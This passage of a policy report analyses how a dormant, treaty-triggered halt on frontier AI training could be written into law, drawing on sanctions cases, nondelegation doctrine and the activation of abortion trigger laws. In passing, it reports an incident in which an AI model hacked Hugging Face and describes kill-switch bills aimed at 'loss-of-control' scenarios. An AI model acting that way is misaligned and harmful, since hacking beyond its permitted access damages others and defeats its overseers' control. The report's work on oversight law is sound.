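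Courts need a chance to correct mistakes, but the halt should probably continue while they decide. The TikTok law sent challenges directly to a federal appeals court, yet the Supreme Court's ruling still came just over eight months after the company sued. With nine months' warning, a halt that waited for a similar case would start only a few weeks before the danger point. The statute could name one court, require a decision within 30 days and let judges see classified evidence in private. It could also let a judge exempt a training run that clearly falls outside the finding without suspending the whole halt. The 1994 order on Rwanda expressly created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government, but a court would probably not accept so little protection for an American company facing closure.

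The UN sanctions laws of 1945 and 1946 have no expiry date. An expiry date for a halt statute would reassure legislators and force them to update it, but it could leave the country without a statute when the warning came. Clinton's order on Rwanda partly relied on the Export Administration Act, which expired less than three months later. Presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls going for most of the next 24 years. A permanent halt statute with a compulsory review every two years would be safer, because the law would stay in force even if the legislature missed a review.

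Each activation should have a time limit, since a temporary halt could otherwise become permanent without anyone voting for it. Six months would give experts time to study the problem, and the treaty council could then renew the halt by making a new finding. Requiring each legislature to vote on the renewal as well would be more democratic, but any legislature could then end its own country's halt while other countries continued theirs. Governments have sometimes ended international measures early anyway. President Carter lifted American sanctions on Rhodesia on 16 December 1979, five days before the Security Council ended them.

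Two recent bills make the end of a restriction depend on other government action. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. The Senate could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and a department that opposed the pause could shorten it by issuing weak rules. An earlier Sanders bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a safety law, which could take decades.

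### What current laws and bills could do

None of the main AI laws in force would let an official carry out a halt required by a treaty. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because the Commission can recall released models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding information and evaluating models. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the Commission may know about large runs before they finish. But it could not stop them, because the act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market.

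California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. These reports could help a treaty's technical body make its finding, but neither law gives state officials the power to stop training.

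The closest American proposal to a halt statute is probably the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July 2026. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill followed an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

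The bill would apply during a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. A treaty would need a much broader trigger. The bill would cover a model that had already attacked a computer network, but probably not a finding that the next generation of models would be too dangerous to train.

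Hawley's bill would set up a federal testing programme within 90 days. The bill's definition of an adverse incident includes loss of control. According to Congress.wiki, the programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would give the government more evidence and a plan for later legislation, which Congress would still have to pass.

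The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would begin as soon as the bill became law, with no dormant stage, and companies would later need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. A new department would also review development plans and approve models before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the pause does not depend on one. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, which he hopes might attract some Republicans.

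| Law or bill | What it could do on activation | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate, restrict or recall a model on the market | Stop training before release |
| California and New York laws | Provide incident reports and fine companies that fail to report | Stop training |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Shut down a model that has acted dangerously | Probably not stop training because of a treaty finding |
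| Hawley bill | Test models and fine companies that do not comply | Start a general halt without another law |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Continue a pause already in force, or control new models through charters | Wait for a treaty finding before pausing |

Congress could turn the Sanders-Casar bill into a halt statute by making its pause start on the day of a treaty finding, but it would also have to set up the bill's department before then. The bill currently uses the pause to gain time for that work, while a dormant halt would need the department's staff, rules and inspectors in place before the pause began.

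Amending the AI Kill Switch Act may be easier, because it already has sponsors from both parties. It would need a second trigger based on the treaty council's finding, a power to stop all covered training instead of a single model, and duties for data-centre owners. Each addition would make the bill harder to pass, and its Republican supporters might well object most to the treaty trigger.

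## Constitutional limits on letting an outside body switch on domestic duties

Under a halt statute tied to a treaty, legislators decide in advance what the law forbids, and an international council later decides when the ban starts. Most of the council's members would be foreigners whom the country's voters could not remove. A company told to stop a training run would have good reason to argue that the country's constitution does not allow such a council to start the ban.

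Judges have considered most parts of that argument in cases about embargoes, tariffs, pesticides and frozen bank accounts. They rarely object to a law merely because its effect depends on a later event. They object more often when an outside body also writes part of the rule, or when the people affected cannot challenge a finding.

### Laws that wait for an event

In 1810 Britain and France were both interfering with American shipping. Under a law Congress passed that year, if the president proclaimed that one of them had stopped and the other did not follow within three months, a ban on trade with the second country would revive. President Madison proclaimed in November that France had stopped. France went on seizing American ships, but the ban on British goods took effect, and officials seized the cargo of the ship *Aurora*. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in 1813 in *The Brig Aurora*.

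The Court went further in *Field v. Clark* in 1892. A tariff act let the president end duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and a few other goods from countries whose tariffs on American products he considered unreasonable. The Court upheld the act, describing the president as a "mere agent" of Congress who declared that the triggering event had occurred. Deciding whether a tariff is unreasonable takes judgement, as would deciding whether people are close to losing control of AI.

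Even judges who want tight limits on Congress accept laws of this kind. In *Gundy v. United States*, Justice Neil Gorsuch (2019) dissented from a ruling that let the Attorney General decide how a sex-offender registration law applied to people convicted before it passed. He argued that Congress had given away its power to make law, but he accepted that once Congress has written a rule for private conduct, it can make the rule's application depend on a finding by the executive. For example, Congress allowed the Brooklyn Bridge on condition that the Secretary of War found it would not obstruct ships. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined the dissent.

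A dormant halt should therefore survive the objection that it takes effect later. But in all these cases an American official declared that the condition had been met, so they give less support to a halt that a foreign council can start on its own.

### How much Congress must decide itself

The nondelegation doctrine bars the U.S. Congress from giving its lawmaking power to anyone else. Courts apply it by asking whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever carries out the law. The leading recent case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decide how much phone companies must pay into the fund, and the challengers argued that this gave the agency a power to tax. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because Congress had made clear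 the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority.

The Court expects more guidance when a measure could affect the whole national economy, as a halt might. Still, the test is not hard to pass. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), counts only two statutes that the Court has struck down on this ground, both in 1935. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but set no criteria for doing so. A statute that let an official stop training "when appropriate" would have the same fault. A statute would probably pass if it defined loss of control, specified the training it covered and set a standard of evidence.

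Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine will stay this weak. The *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, suggests that the Court is losing interest in strengthening it, probably because other rulings already restrain agencies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that the Court's precedents don't prevent it from striking down a law in a future case. A treaty that might lie dormant for ten years should be able to survive review by a stricter Court.

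*Consumers' Research* also covers advice from outside government. A private company estimates the fund's costs for the FCC, and the challengers argued that the agency rubber-stamped its figures. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the approval rate irrelevant as long as a recommendation "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". On that reasoning, an official could approve every finding a treaty council made, provided the official had the power to refuse.

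But silence might not count as approval. Under FCC rules, the payment rate takes effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days after publishing it. The Court accepted this because the agency had reviewed the figures before publication. The halt statute clause suggested earlier has no such review, since a council finding takes effect after 24 hours unless the president suspends it. The clause is therefore open to challenge in the United States. Comparing the council to a private adviser also understates the problem, because the FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, and no American official would have that control over a treaty council.

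In his separate opinion in the case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh writes that the doctrine should have an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy, which would make a halt easier to defend. But he sees a serious constitutional problem when Congress gives power to officials whom the president cannot dismiss, because voters then have nobody to hold responsible. A foreign council would be even further from the voters' control. The certifying official should therefore be someone the president can dismiss, such as a cabinet secretary, advised by a technical agency.

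### When treaty bodies make new rules

American judges have been most suspicious when a treaty body settled details the treaty had left open. The main case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had until 2005 to stop producing and using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses. They also set conditions, one of which was that countries should take existing stocks into account before producing more.

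The US environmental agency adopted the tonnage in its rules. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the agency had ignored the conditions. Congress had told the agency to grant exemptions only to the extent "consistent with the Montreal Protocol", so the group argued that the parties' later decisions were binding in American law.

The court disagreed. If the decisions were law, either Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body or the parties had changed a treaty without the Senate's consent. The judges avoided ruling on whether the Constitution permits either by reading the protocol as creating "an ongoing international political commitment" that courts could not enforce. They compared it to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and wrote that nobody would think this agreement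 had changed American law.

Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), by a lawyer who had served on the American delegation to the Montreal Protocol meetings, objected that the court had overlooked the possibility that a decision can bind the United States internationally even if American courts cannot enforce it. This happened later in *Medellín*. A halt treaty has to avoid creating obligations that bind the country but are unenforceable in its courts.

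The ruling is narrow. One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, wrote separately that the holding was "precise and limited". The court also noted, without questioning it, that Congress had defined the protocol to include "adjustments", the formal changes to its limits that the parties can make without ratification. The decisions on critical uses were not adjustments, and the statute did not mention them. A halt statute should therefore refer expressly to the council's finding and state its legal consequences.

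A finding that the trigger has been met also differs from the methyl bromide decisions because it sets the date on which a ban written by Congress begins, while those decisions added conditions that Congress had never seen. Changes to the compute limit would be much closer to the 2006 case. Congress itself was cautious about such changes to the methyl bromide schedule. After the parties brought the deadline forward in 1997, it told the agency to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, so that later changes would not automatically apply. The range of compute limits suggested earlier would be a less rigid way for Congress to keep control.

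A later case is more encouraging. In 2010 the parties to the convention on pollution from ships created a zone off North America, including much of the Alaskan coast, where ships must burn cleaner fuel. The Secretary of State could have rejected the change but did not, and neither the Senate nor the full Congress voted on it. Alaska sued, joined by a business group, claiming violations of the Treaty Clause, the separation of powers and the nondelegation doctrine. In *State of Alaska et al. v. Kerry et al* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska dismissed every claim. According to AJOT, a transport news outlet, the court relied on the Senate's approval of the convention and on the specific statute Congress had passed to carry it out.

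The Alaska ruling is good evidence that American companies can owe new duties because of a vote at a treaty body. But it comes from a single trial judge, and the United States had proposed the zone, so the ruling is a weaker precedent for a finding that the American government opposed.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how broadly to read a statute that carries out a treaty. Carol Anne Bond had spread chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, burning the woman's thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute. The Court threw out her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover such a local crime. Three justices would have ruled that the Constitution did not permit the statute to reach her.

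Frontier training is hardly a local matter, and Congress could regulate it under its commerce power without relying on the treaty. But the statute should expressly cover private companies that train models inside the United States, even for their own use. Otherwise a company could argue, as Bond did, that a law about an international danger was not meant to cover it.

### Emergency powers are a poor substitute

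A president without a halt statute might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows wide control over foreign trade and property during a declared emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains that the majority held that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them.

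A halt is not a tax, and the act lets a president "prevent or prohibit" certain foreign dealings, so it might still support a ban on sending chips abroad. But it would be a weak basis for stopping an American company from training its own model at home, because the act requires an emergency that comes largely from outside the United States.

Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress before the executive can act on a matter of great economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Halting frontier training would surely be a major step, but Kavanaugh had noted in *Consumers' Research* that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. A drafter can avoid the dispute by writing that the Secretary "may order any person to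 stop training an AI model".

The government had also relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, in which the Court upheld President Reagan's suspension of Americans' claims against Iran although no statute expressly allowed it. The Court called that case "exceedingly narrow", which leaves a president less room to act without express permission from a statute.

The tariffs nevertheless lasted more than a year, because lower courts paused their own rulings against them during the appeals. An improvised halt might last as long, which would be enough to cover a nine-month warning. But no government could count on that, since a judge could suspend the halt within days, as judges did with some of the state abortion laws described in the next section.

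### European limits

European courts have dealt with a closer parallel, UN sanctions lists, through which an international committee can freeze the property of named people. *Ahmed* concerned two orders that British ministers had made under the loosely worded United Nations Act 1946. One let the Treasury freeze a person's assets on reasonable suspicion of terrorism. The other automatically froze the assets of anyone on a UN list.

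In *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others (FC)* (2010), the UK Supreme Court rejected both orders. The order with the suspicion test went further than the UN had required, so it exceeded the ministers' powers. The order imposing an automatic freeze did only what the UN required, but people on the list had no way to challenge their listing before a judge. On this second order, the Court held by six votes to one that Parliament's general words did not authorise such serious interference with basic rights.

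A country that the UN did not name had asked for one of the men, Hani Youssef, to be put on the list. The British government opposed his listing and was trying to have him removed, but its own order froze his assets anyway. A fully automatic halt could likewise force a government to close down its own companies because of a finding its experts believed was wrong.

The government asked the UK Supreme Court to suspend its order to allow time for a replacement. On 4 February, eight days after the main ruling, the court refused because it did not want to obscure the effect of its judgment. Six days later, Parliament passed a temporary act to restore the terrorism freezes. That was quick, but in a similar gap an AI company could resume training and perhaps copy its model abroad.

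An act of Parliament that clearly imposes the halt would solve the problem of authority, because British courts cannot strike down an act. But it would not by itself make the procedure fair. Lord Brown, the one dissenter, pointed out that an act carrying out the same UN decisions would have the same defect, so the act would also need to give companies a way to appeal.

The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in September 2008. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on the UN list, and an EU regulation froze his assets. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a proper chance to answer it. It held that the regulation was open to review even though it carried out a UN decision. Unlike the British court, it left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure. The EU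 tried again to freeze his assets, this time giving him a short summary of reasons, but that also failed in court.

In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland over the confiscation of assets belonging to an Iraqi official and a company he ran, both on a UN list. Swiss courts had refused to review whether the listing was justified. The Court held that they should at least have checked that it was not arbitrary.

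A treaty council should therefore send its reasons and evidence along with its finding. Some of the evidence might be secret test results or details that would help someone build a dangerous model, so governments would need to agree in advance which judges could see it. If the council refused to share evidence with any court, European judges could well set aside the resulting orders.

Germany's constitutional court is more concerned with parliament's role. In 2009 it approved the EU's Lisbon Treaty but required the German parliament to pass a law before the government could agree to certain changes in the EU's powers or voting rules, even where the treaty needed no new ratification. In 2011, in a case about loans to Greece, it warned against permanent treaty arrangements that made Germany liable for other states' voluntary decisions, especially where the costs were hard to predict. That ruling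 was about public money, but it suggests that a halt with a fixed scope and time limit would be legally safer in Germany than an open-ended power to close an industry.

Ireland may need a referendum, because a duty to follow a council's finding might restrict the state's freedom to decide its own foreign policy. In 1987 its Supreme Court ruled in *Crotty* that one part of a European treaty would do this, so the government could not ratify it. Voters then approved a constitutional amendment, but the treaty entered into force six months late for every member.

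In 2022 the Irish court also ruled, by four votes to three, that Ireland could not ratify the EU's trade agreement with Canada under its existing law, because Irish courts would have had to enforce the awards of investment tribunals almost automatically. The court indicated that an ordinary statute giving judges more power to refuse enforcement would solve the problem. Allowing an appeal to an Irish judge might make a halt easier for Ireland to accept.

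### What a halted company could claim

The US government must pay for private property it takes for public use, but an order to stop using property does not usually count as taking it. In 1942 the government closed gold mines so that miners would work on more useful metals, and the mines stayed shut for nearly three years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that their owners were not entitled to compensation. In 2002 it also ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

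For orders of this kind, courts generally weigh the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. A halt that lets companies go on selling existing models should be fairly easy to defend on all three. A statute that warned companies years in advance would also weaken any claim that they had not expected the halt.

Seizing chips is riskier, because the government would probably have to pay for them. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay farmers when it demanded part of their raisin crop, even though it only aimed to stabilise prices. Compensation claims should not delay a halt, however, because the usual remedy is payment afterwards.

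Foreign owners might also be able to take the government to arbitration if their home country has an investment treaty with it, as the Yukos shareholders did with Russia. The parties to a halt treaty could agree to bar such claims by each other's investors, but they could not remove the rights of investors from other countries without those countries' consent.

A company could also complain that it had no hearing. American courts allow officials to act first in an emergency and hear objections soon afterwards. In 1908, for example, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food it believed was rotten without a prior hearing. Courts also rarely require individual hearings for a rule that covers a whole industry, so a general halt based on the state of the field, as in Barten's 2024 proposal, would be less likely to need them. The 2025 version, which pauses one company's model because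 of a finding about that model, would need a more careful hearing.

The free speech argument is harder to predict. In 2000 and 2001, two federal appeals courts held that computer code can be speech, but they also recognised that code performs functions, which governments have more freedom to regulate. A limit on the number of operations in a training run applies regardless of what the model would output, so courts would probably ask only whether the limit served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. The law on TikTok survived a test of this kind in January 2025. A ban on publishing research about training methods would be much harder to defend.

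### Five ways to connect the finding to the law

The time estimates in this table assume that the statute is already in place. The estimates for an official who may decline are based on the American sanctions orders described earlier. Those for a confirmation vote are based on the 2008 bank rescue, which Congress passed 13 days after the Treasury sent its proposal.

| Design | Legal risk | Days added |
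|---|---|---|
| The finding takes effect automatically | High in the US and Ireland; lower in Britain with a clear act and an appeal | 0–1 |
| An official must certify that the statute's test is met | Low if the official makes a real decision | 1–3, with a deadline in the statute |
| An official may decline for wider reasons | Low in court if the statute lists the reasons | 9–61, or never |
| One chamber can veto the halt | The veto is invalid in the US | 0 |
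| The legislature must confirm the halt before it starts | Very low | About 13, or never |

Letting the outside body's finding take effect automatically would save at most a few days compared with certification, a small gain given the risk that a judge suspends the halt for months. No American court has ruled directly on this design. One might accept it if Congress defined the finding as a fact that triggers a ban Congress itself enacted, but the first test would come during the emergency.

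Certification by an official fits the old American cases best. The official should decide whether the evidence meets the test in the statute. Signing cannot be mandatory, because the council's decision would then in effect apply automatically. The official might therefore disagree with the council and leave the country in breach of the treaty, but only by rejecting the evidence in writing.

An official who may decline to start the halt could also consider the economy, foreign relations or doubts about whether a rival was complying. American courts would find this familiar, because the president has the same freedom under the sanctions law of 1945. But the other parties could not rely on the halt. If the American and Chinese governments could both decline, each would probably wait to see what the other did.

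The US Supreme Court ruled out the legislative veto as a safeguard in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Congress had let either chamber cancel a decision by immigration officials not to deport someone, and in 1975 the House used this power against Jagdish Chadha. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. Congress could still end a halt by passing an ordinary law, but if a president who supported the halt vetoed that law, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto.

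The Court removed the invalid veto from the immigration act and left the rest in force. A halt statute should state that Congress wants the rest of the act to stay in force if a court strikes down any of its safeguards. Otherwise a company could argue that Congress would never have passed the halt without that safeguard, and that the whole act is therefore invalid.

A confirmation vote is the safest design in court because the legislature makes the final decision, but it brings back the vote that advance ratification was supposed to avoid. In 2008 the House rejected the first version of the bank rescue while markets were collapsing, and passed a revised one four days later. With three months' warning, losing even 13 days would be serious, and Congress might also vote no.

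The six-month limit suggested earlier gives legislators much of the same control without delaying the start. *Chadha* does not prevent this, because the halt would end under the terms of a law that Congress had already passed. A much shorter limit, such as 30 days, would let either chamber end the halt early by doing nothing. A clause on these lines would have a good chance of surviving in court:

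> Within 72 hours of receiving a Council finding under Annex A, the Secretary must decide whether the evidence shows a danger of loss of control as defined in section 2. If the Secretary certifies that it does, section 5 [ban on covered training] applies at once and for six months. The Secretary must give reasons to every affected company. A company may appeal to the court named in section 9, and section 5 applies until that court decides.

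If the Secretary missed the deadline, a court could order a decision but could not dictate the answer. This makes the clause weaker than the automatic version against a government that wants to stall. A judge who thought the whole statute unconstitutional might also suspend the ban despite the clause's last sentence.

If the treaty required American and Chinese consent to every finding, as the MIRI version with a two-country council does, the legal risk in the United States would fall further. An American official would already have examined the evidence and agreed, so the Secretary could certify the finding within hours. But either government could then block a halt for everyone, and that drawback outweighs the two days saved.

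## What happened when dormant abortion laws were switched on

A company halted under such a clause would probably go to court at once, and American states have recent experience of such challenges. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that the federal constitution protected a right to abortion. By 2022, thirteen states had passed trigger laws, which would ban abortion only if that ruling were overturned. The Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on 24 June 2022. That one ruling activated thirteen dormant statutes, which differed in wording and were handled by different officials and courts.

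Earlier that month, the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, had sorted the laws by how they would take effect. Three would do so immediately, three after 30 days, and seven once an official certified that *Roe* had been overturned.

| State | Passed | Mechanism | In force from | Court block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2019 | Immediate | 24 June 2022 | 30 June to 1 August 2022 |
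| Louisiana | 2006 | Immediate | 24 June 2022 | Twice between 27 June and 1 August 2022 |
| South Dakota | 2005 | Immediate | 24 June 2022 | None |
| Idaho | 2020 | 30 days after judgment | 25 August 2022 | Partial, over emergency care |
| Tennessee | 2019 | 30 days after judgment | 25 August 2022 | None at activation |
| Texas | 2021 | 30 days after judgment | 25 August 2022 | None at activation |
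| Arkansas | 2019 | Attorney general certifies | 24 June 2022 | None |
| Oklahoma | 2021 | Attorney general certifies | 24 June 2022 | None at activation |
| Missouri | 2019 | Attorney general, governor or legislature certifies | 24 June 2022 | None until December 2024 |
| Utah | 2020 | Legislature's lawyer certifies | 24 June 2022 | From 27 June 2022 |
| Mississippi | 2007 | Attorney general certifies, then 10 days | 7 July 2022 | None |
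| Wyoming | 2022 | Governor certifies, then 5 days | 27 July 2022 | Same day |
| North Dakota | 2007 | Attorney general certifies, then 30 days | Never | From 27 July 2022 |

Seven of the thirteen laws were in force on the day of the ruling. Four of these needed a certificate, so certification takes almost no time if the official is willing. But within five weeks judges had blocked five of the thirteen. Kentucky and Louisiana were enforcing their bans again by early August, while the trigger laws in Utah, Wyoming and North Dakota never came back into use.

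### Missouri: certified within minutes

Attorney General Eric Schmitt activated Missouri's law at 9:22 a.m., minutes after the Court published its opinion, according to The Click. The governor issued a proclamation the same day. Either action would have been enough, as would a resolution of the legislature. A halt statute could also let any one of several officials activate it, so that one reluctant official could not stall it, but the official most eager for a halt would then decide when it began.

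Schmitt had to certify that the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe* and that courts were "reasonably probable" to uphold the ban. He is unlikely to have made the second judgment, a legal prediction, in a few minutes. But a draft of the opinion had leaked in May, so officials had seven weeks to prepare their paperwork.

His speed made little practical difference. Two decades of earlier laws had already restricted abortion in Missouri, according to The Missouri Times' *Little change for Missouri abortion providers after Roe vs Wade decision*. Missouri is therefore weak evidence that a certificate can stop a thriving industry in a morning. It is a closer parallel to a treaty whose audits and reporting duties have applied for years, so that the halt is only the last step.

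Missouri's legislators also wrote a series of narrower bans, starting at 8, 14, 18 and 20 weeks of pregnancy, that would apply if a judge blocked the total ban. In 2019, while *Roe* still stood, a federal judge blocked the whole series at once. A halt statute could include a similar fallback, so that a compute limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would apply if a judge suspended one of 10<sup>25</sup>. This would help only if the judge objected to the number rather than to having a limit at all.

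In 2024, 52% of Missouri voters approved a constitutional amendment that protected abortion rights, and a judge blocked the trigger ban the following month. In November 2026, 55% rejected a measure to undo that amendment, according to *Missouri's support for abortion rights only grew since last vote* (Merchant, 2026). Voters took more than two years to overturn the activated law, so a six-month halt would probably end before a similar campaign could succeed.

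### Texas: 62 days from opinion to ban

The Texas law was due to take effect 30 days after the Supreme Court's judgment. The Court publishes its opinion first and issues the formal judgment later, which leaves the losing side time to ask for a rehearing. In *Dobbs* the gap was 32 days, so the Texas ban began on 25 August, 62 days after the ruling.

Texas also had an abortion ban from the 1850s that it had never formally repealed. On the day of the ruling, Attorney General Ken Paxton advised that prosecutors could enforce it immediately. Clinics stopped work, although a federal appeals court had held in 2004 that later laws had replaced the old ban. A county judge blocked the ban within days. The Texas Supreme Court then let the state enforce it through civil suits but not prosecutions. Doctors spent most of the summer unsure which law applied, and most did not risk performing abortions.

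An AI company's lawyers might be just as cautious during a gap like this, but a company a few weeks from finishing a valuable model might decide to carry on. Utah's law dealt with overlapping statutes through a simple clause saying that the new chapter prevailed over any conflicting state law.

Once the Texas ban was in force, the dispute moved to its medical exception. *Some States Are Ready To Punish Abortion in a Post-Roe World* (2022), from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that opposes the bans, reprints the exception, which allows a doctor to perform an abortion if a life-threatening condition puts the woman at risk of death or at "serious risk of substantial impairment of a major bodily function". A doctor who misjudged this could face up to 99 years in prison. Women who had been refused treatment sued, and in May 2024 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the exception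 as written and explained that doctors need not wait until death is imminent. The legislature rewrote the exception in 2025, nearly three years after the ban took effect.

### North Dakota: a certificate sent too early

North Dakota's ban was to begin on the thirtieth day after the attorney general certified "the issuance of the judgment". Attorney General Drew Wrigley sent his certificate on 28 June and announced that the ban would start on 28 July. The state's only abortion clinic sued, arguing that there was no judgment to certify yet.

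Judge Bruce Romanick agreed on 27 July, the day before the ban was due to start. Shortly after the ruling, Wrigley set off to deliver a second certificate (Kolpack, 2022, *Judge puts North Dakota abortion trigger law on hold*). The new certificate restarted the thirty days. On 25 August, with one day left, Romanick blocked the ban again, this time in a case about the state constitution.

The first delay "effectively gave the clinic time to move" to Moorhead, Minnesota, a few miles away, without a gap in services, according to MPR News' *Judge puts hold on North Dakota trigger law banning abortion* (2022). An AI company could use a similar delay to move to another jurisdiction without interrupting its work.

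In *Wrigley v. Romanick* (2023), the North Dakota Supreme Court left the second block in place because the state constitution probably protected abortions needed to preserve a woman's life or health. No majority of that court had ever settled whether such a right existed. The legislature replaced the trigger law the next month, while the block was still in force, so a statute that had waited fifteen years never operated.

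Romanick struck down the replacement in September 2024. On appeal, three of the five justices agreed that it was unconstitutionally vague, but North Dakota's constitution requires four votes to strike down a statute. The ban therefore came back into force on 21 November 2025 (Dura 2025, *Abortion banned again in North Dakota*), 41 months after *Dobbs*.

A drafter can avoid Wrigley's mistake by tying the halt to one dated document, such as the treaty council's notice, and stating the hour at which the halt begins. Similar terms such as "finding", "decision" and "determination" can refer to different events. If the council votes on Monday and signs the text on Friday, lawyers will argue about whether the vote or the signing counted.

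### Wyoming: an amendment meant for something else

Wyoming passed its law in March 2022, only three months before *Dobbs*. The attorney general had up to 30 days to review the ruling and advise the governor, who certified it on 22 July. The ban took effect five days later, and a judge blocked it the same day.

The clinics and doctors who sued relied mainly on a 2012 amendment to the state constitution, which gives competent adults the right to make their own health care decisions. Its supporters were protesting President Obama's health insurance law, and probably few of them were thinking about abortion. The legislature replaced the trigger ban in 2023, but the same judge blocked the new ban and later struck it down. Wyoming's supreme court agreed with her in January 2026.

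Officials reviewing a halt statute would check the obvious objections, such as delegation and compensation, but in Wyoming the decisive constitutional text came from an unrelated political fight. Although a federal halt would not have to satisfy state constitutions, every country in the treaty has its own constitution, and some will contain provisions that raise unexpected objections.

### Lawsuits that could not start earlier

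Nobody had much reason to challenge these laws while *Roe* stood, and courts would probably have refused to hear a challenge, because American judges generally decline to rule on a law that has not affected anyone and may never do so. The arguments therefore went untested for up to seventeen years, and judges then had to deal with them in days.

A fixed starting date avoids this problem. The TikTok law had one, and the Supreme Court ruled on the law two days before it took effect. A dormant halt has no date, so drafters need another way to get an early ruling. The duties that apply from the start would help, because a company that has to register its chips can sue over that duty immediately. The court could then decide what counts as frontier training and whether Congress may regulate it, though probably not whether the halt itself is lawful.

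Congress could go further by requiring a short test pause every year. A company ordered to stop for a day would lose money, which would give it grounds to sue over the power to stop training. It would be much better for the government to lose that case during a test than during an emergency. Some other countries have an easier way to settle constitutional questions in advance. Ireland's president can send a bill to the supreme court before signing it, and if the court upholds the bill, nobody can challenge its constitutionality later.

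Early cases would not end the litigation, as Idaho shows. In August 2026, four years after the state's ban took effect, a federal judge ruled that the US Constitution protects some abortions needed for a woman's health, the first such ruling since *Dobbs*. The judge then limited the order to the one doctor who had sued, and on 30 October an appeals court voted two to one to pause it (Wiessner 2026, *US court lifts ruling requiring Idaho to allow some abortions*).

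A court order that protects one doctor leaves a state's abortion ban almost intact. But a handful of companies do most frontier training, so an order protecting one of them could defeat much of the purpose of a halt. Its competitors would then ask for the same treatment, and foreign governments would ask why they should keep holding back their own companies.

### Vague exceptions and reluctant prosecutors

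The North Dakota justices who found the replacement ban vague said that a law needs more precise wording when it carries criminal penalties. The lower-court judge had found that the health exception combined an objective test (what a reasonable doctor would think) with a subjective one (what the doctor in question intended), so doctors could not tell which one a court would apply.

A halt's exemption for safety research would be open to the same attack. A regulator could reduce the risk by ruling on real projects while the halt is dormant, so that companies already have examples when it begins. Reserving criminal penalties for people who defy a direct order would also make the wording easier to defend.

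Some of the officials responsible for enforcing the bans did not want to do so. On the day *Dobbs* was decided, more than 80 elected prosecutors across the country pledged not to bring abortion cases, including several in large Texas counties. In North Dakota, the prosecutors of four counties agreed not to enforce the replacement ban until the lawsuit ended, according to Kiowa County Press' *North Dakota Supreme Court denies state's request to reinstate abortion ban*.

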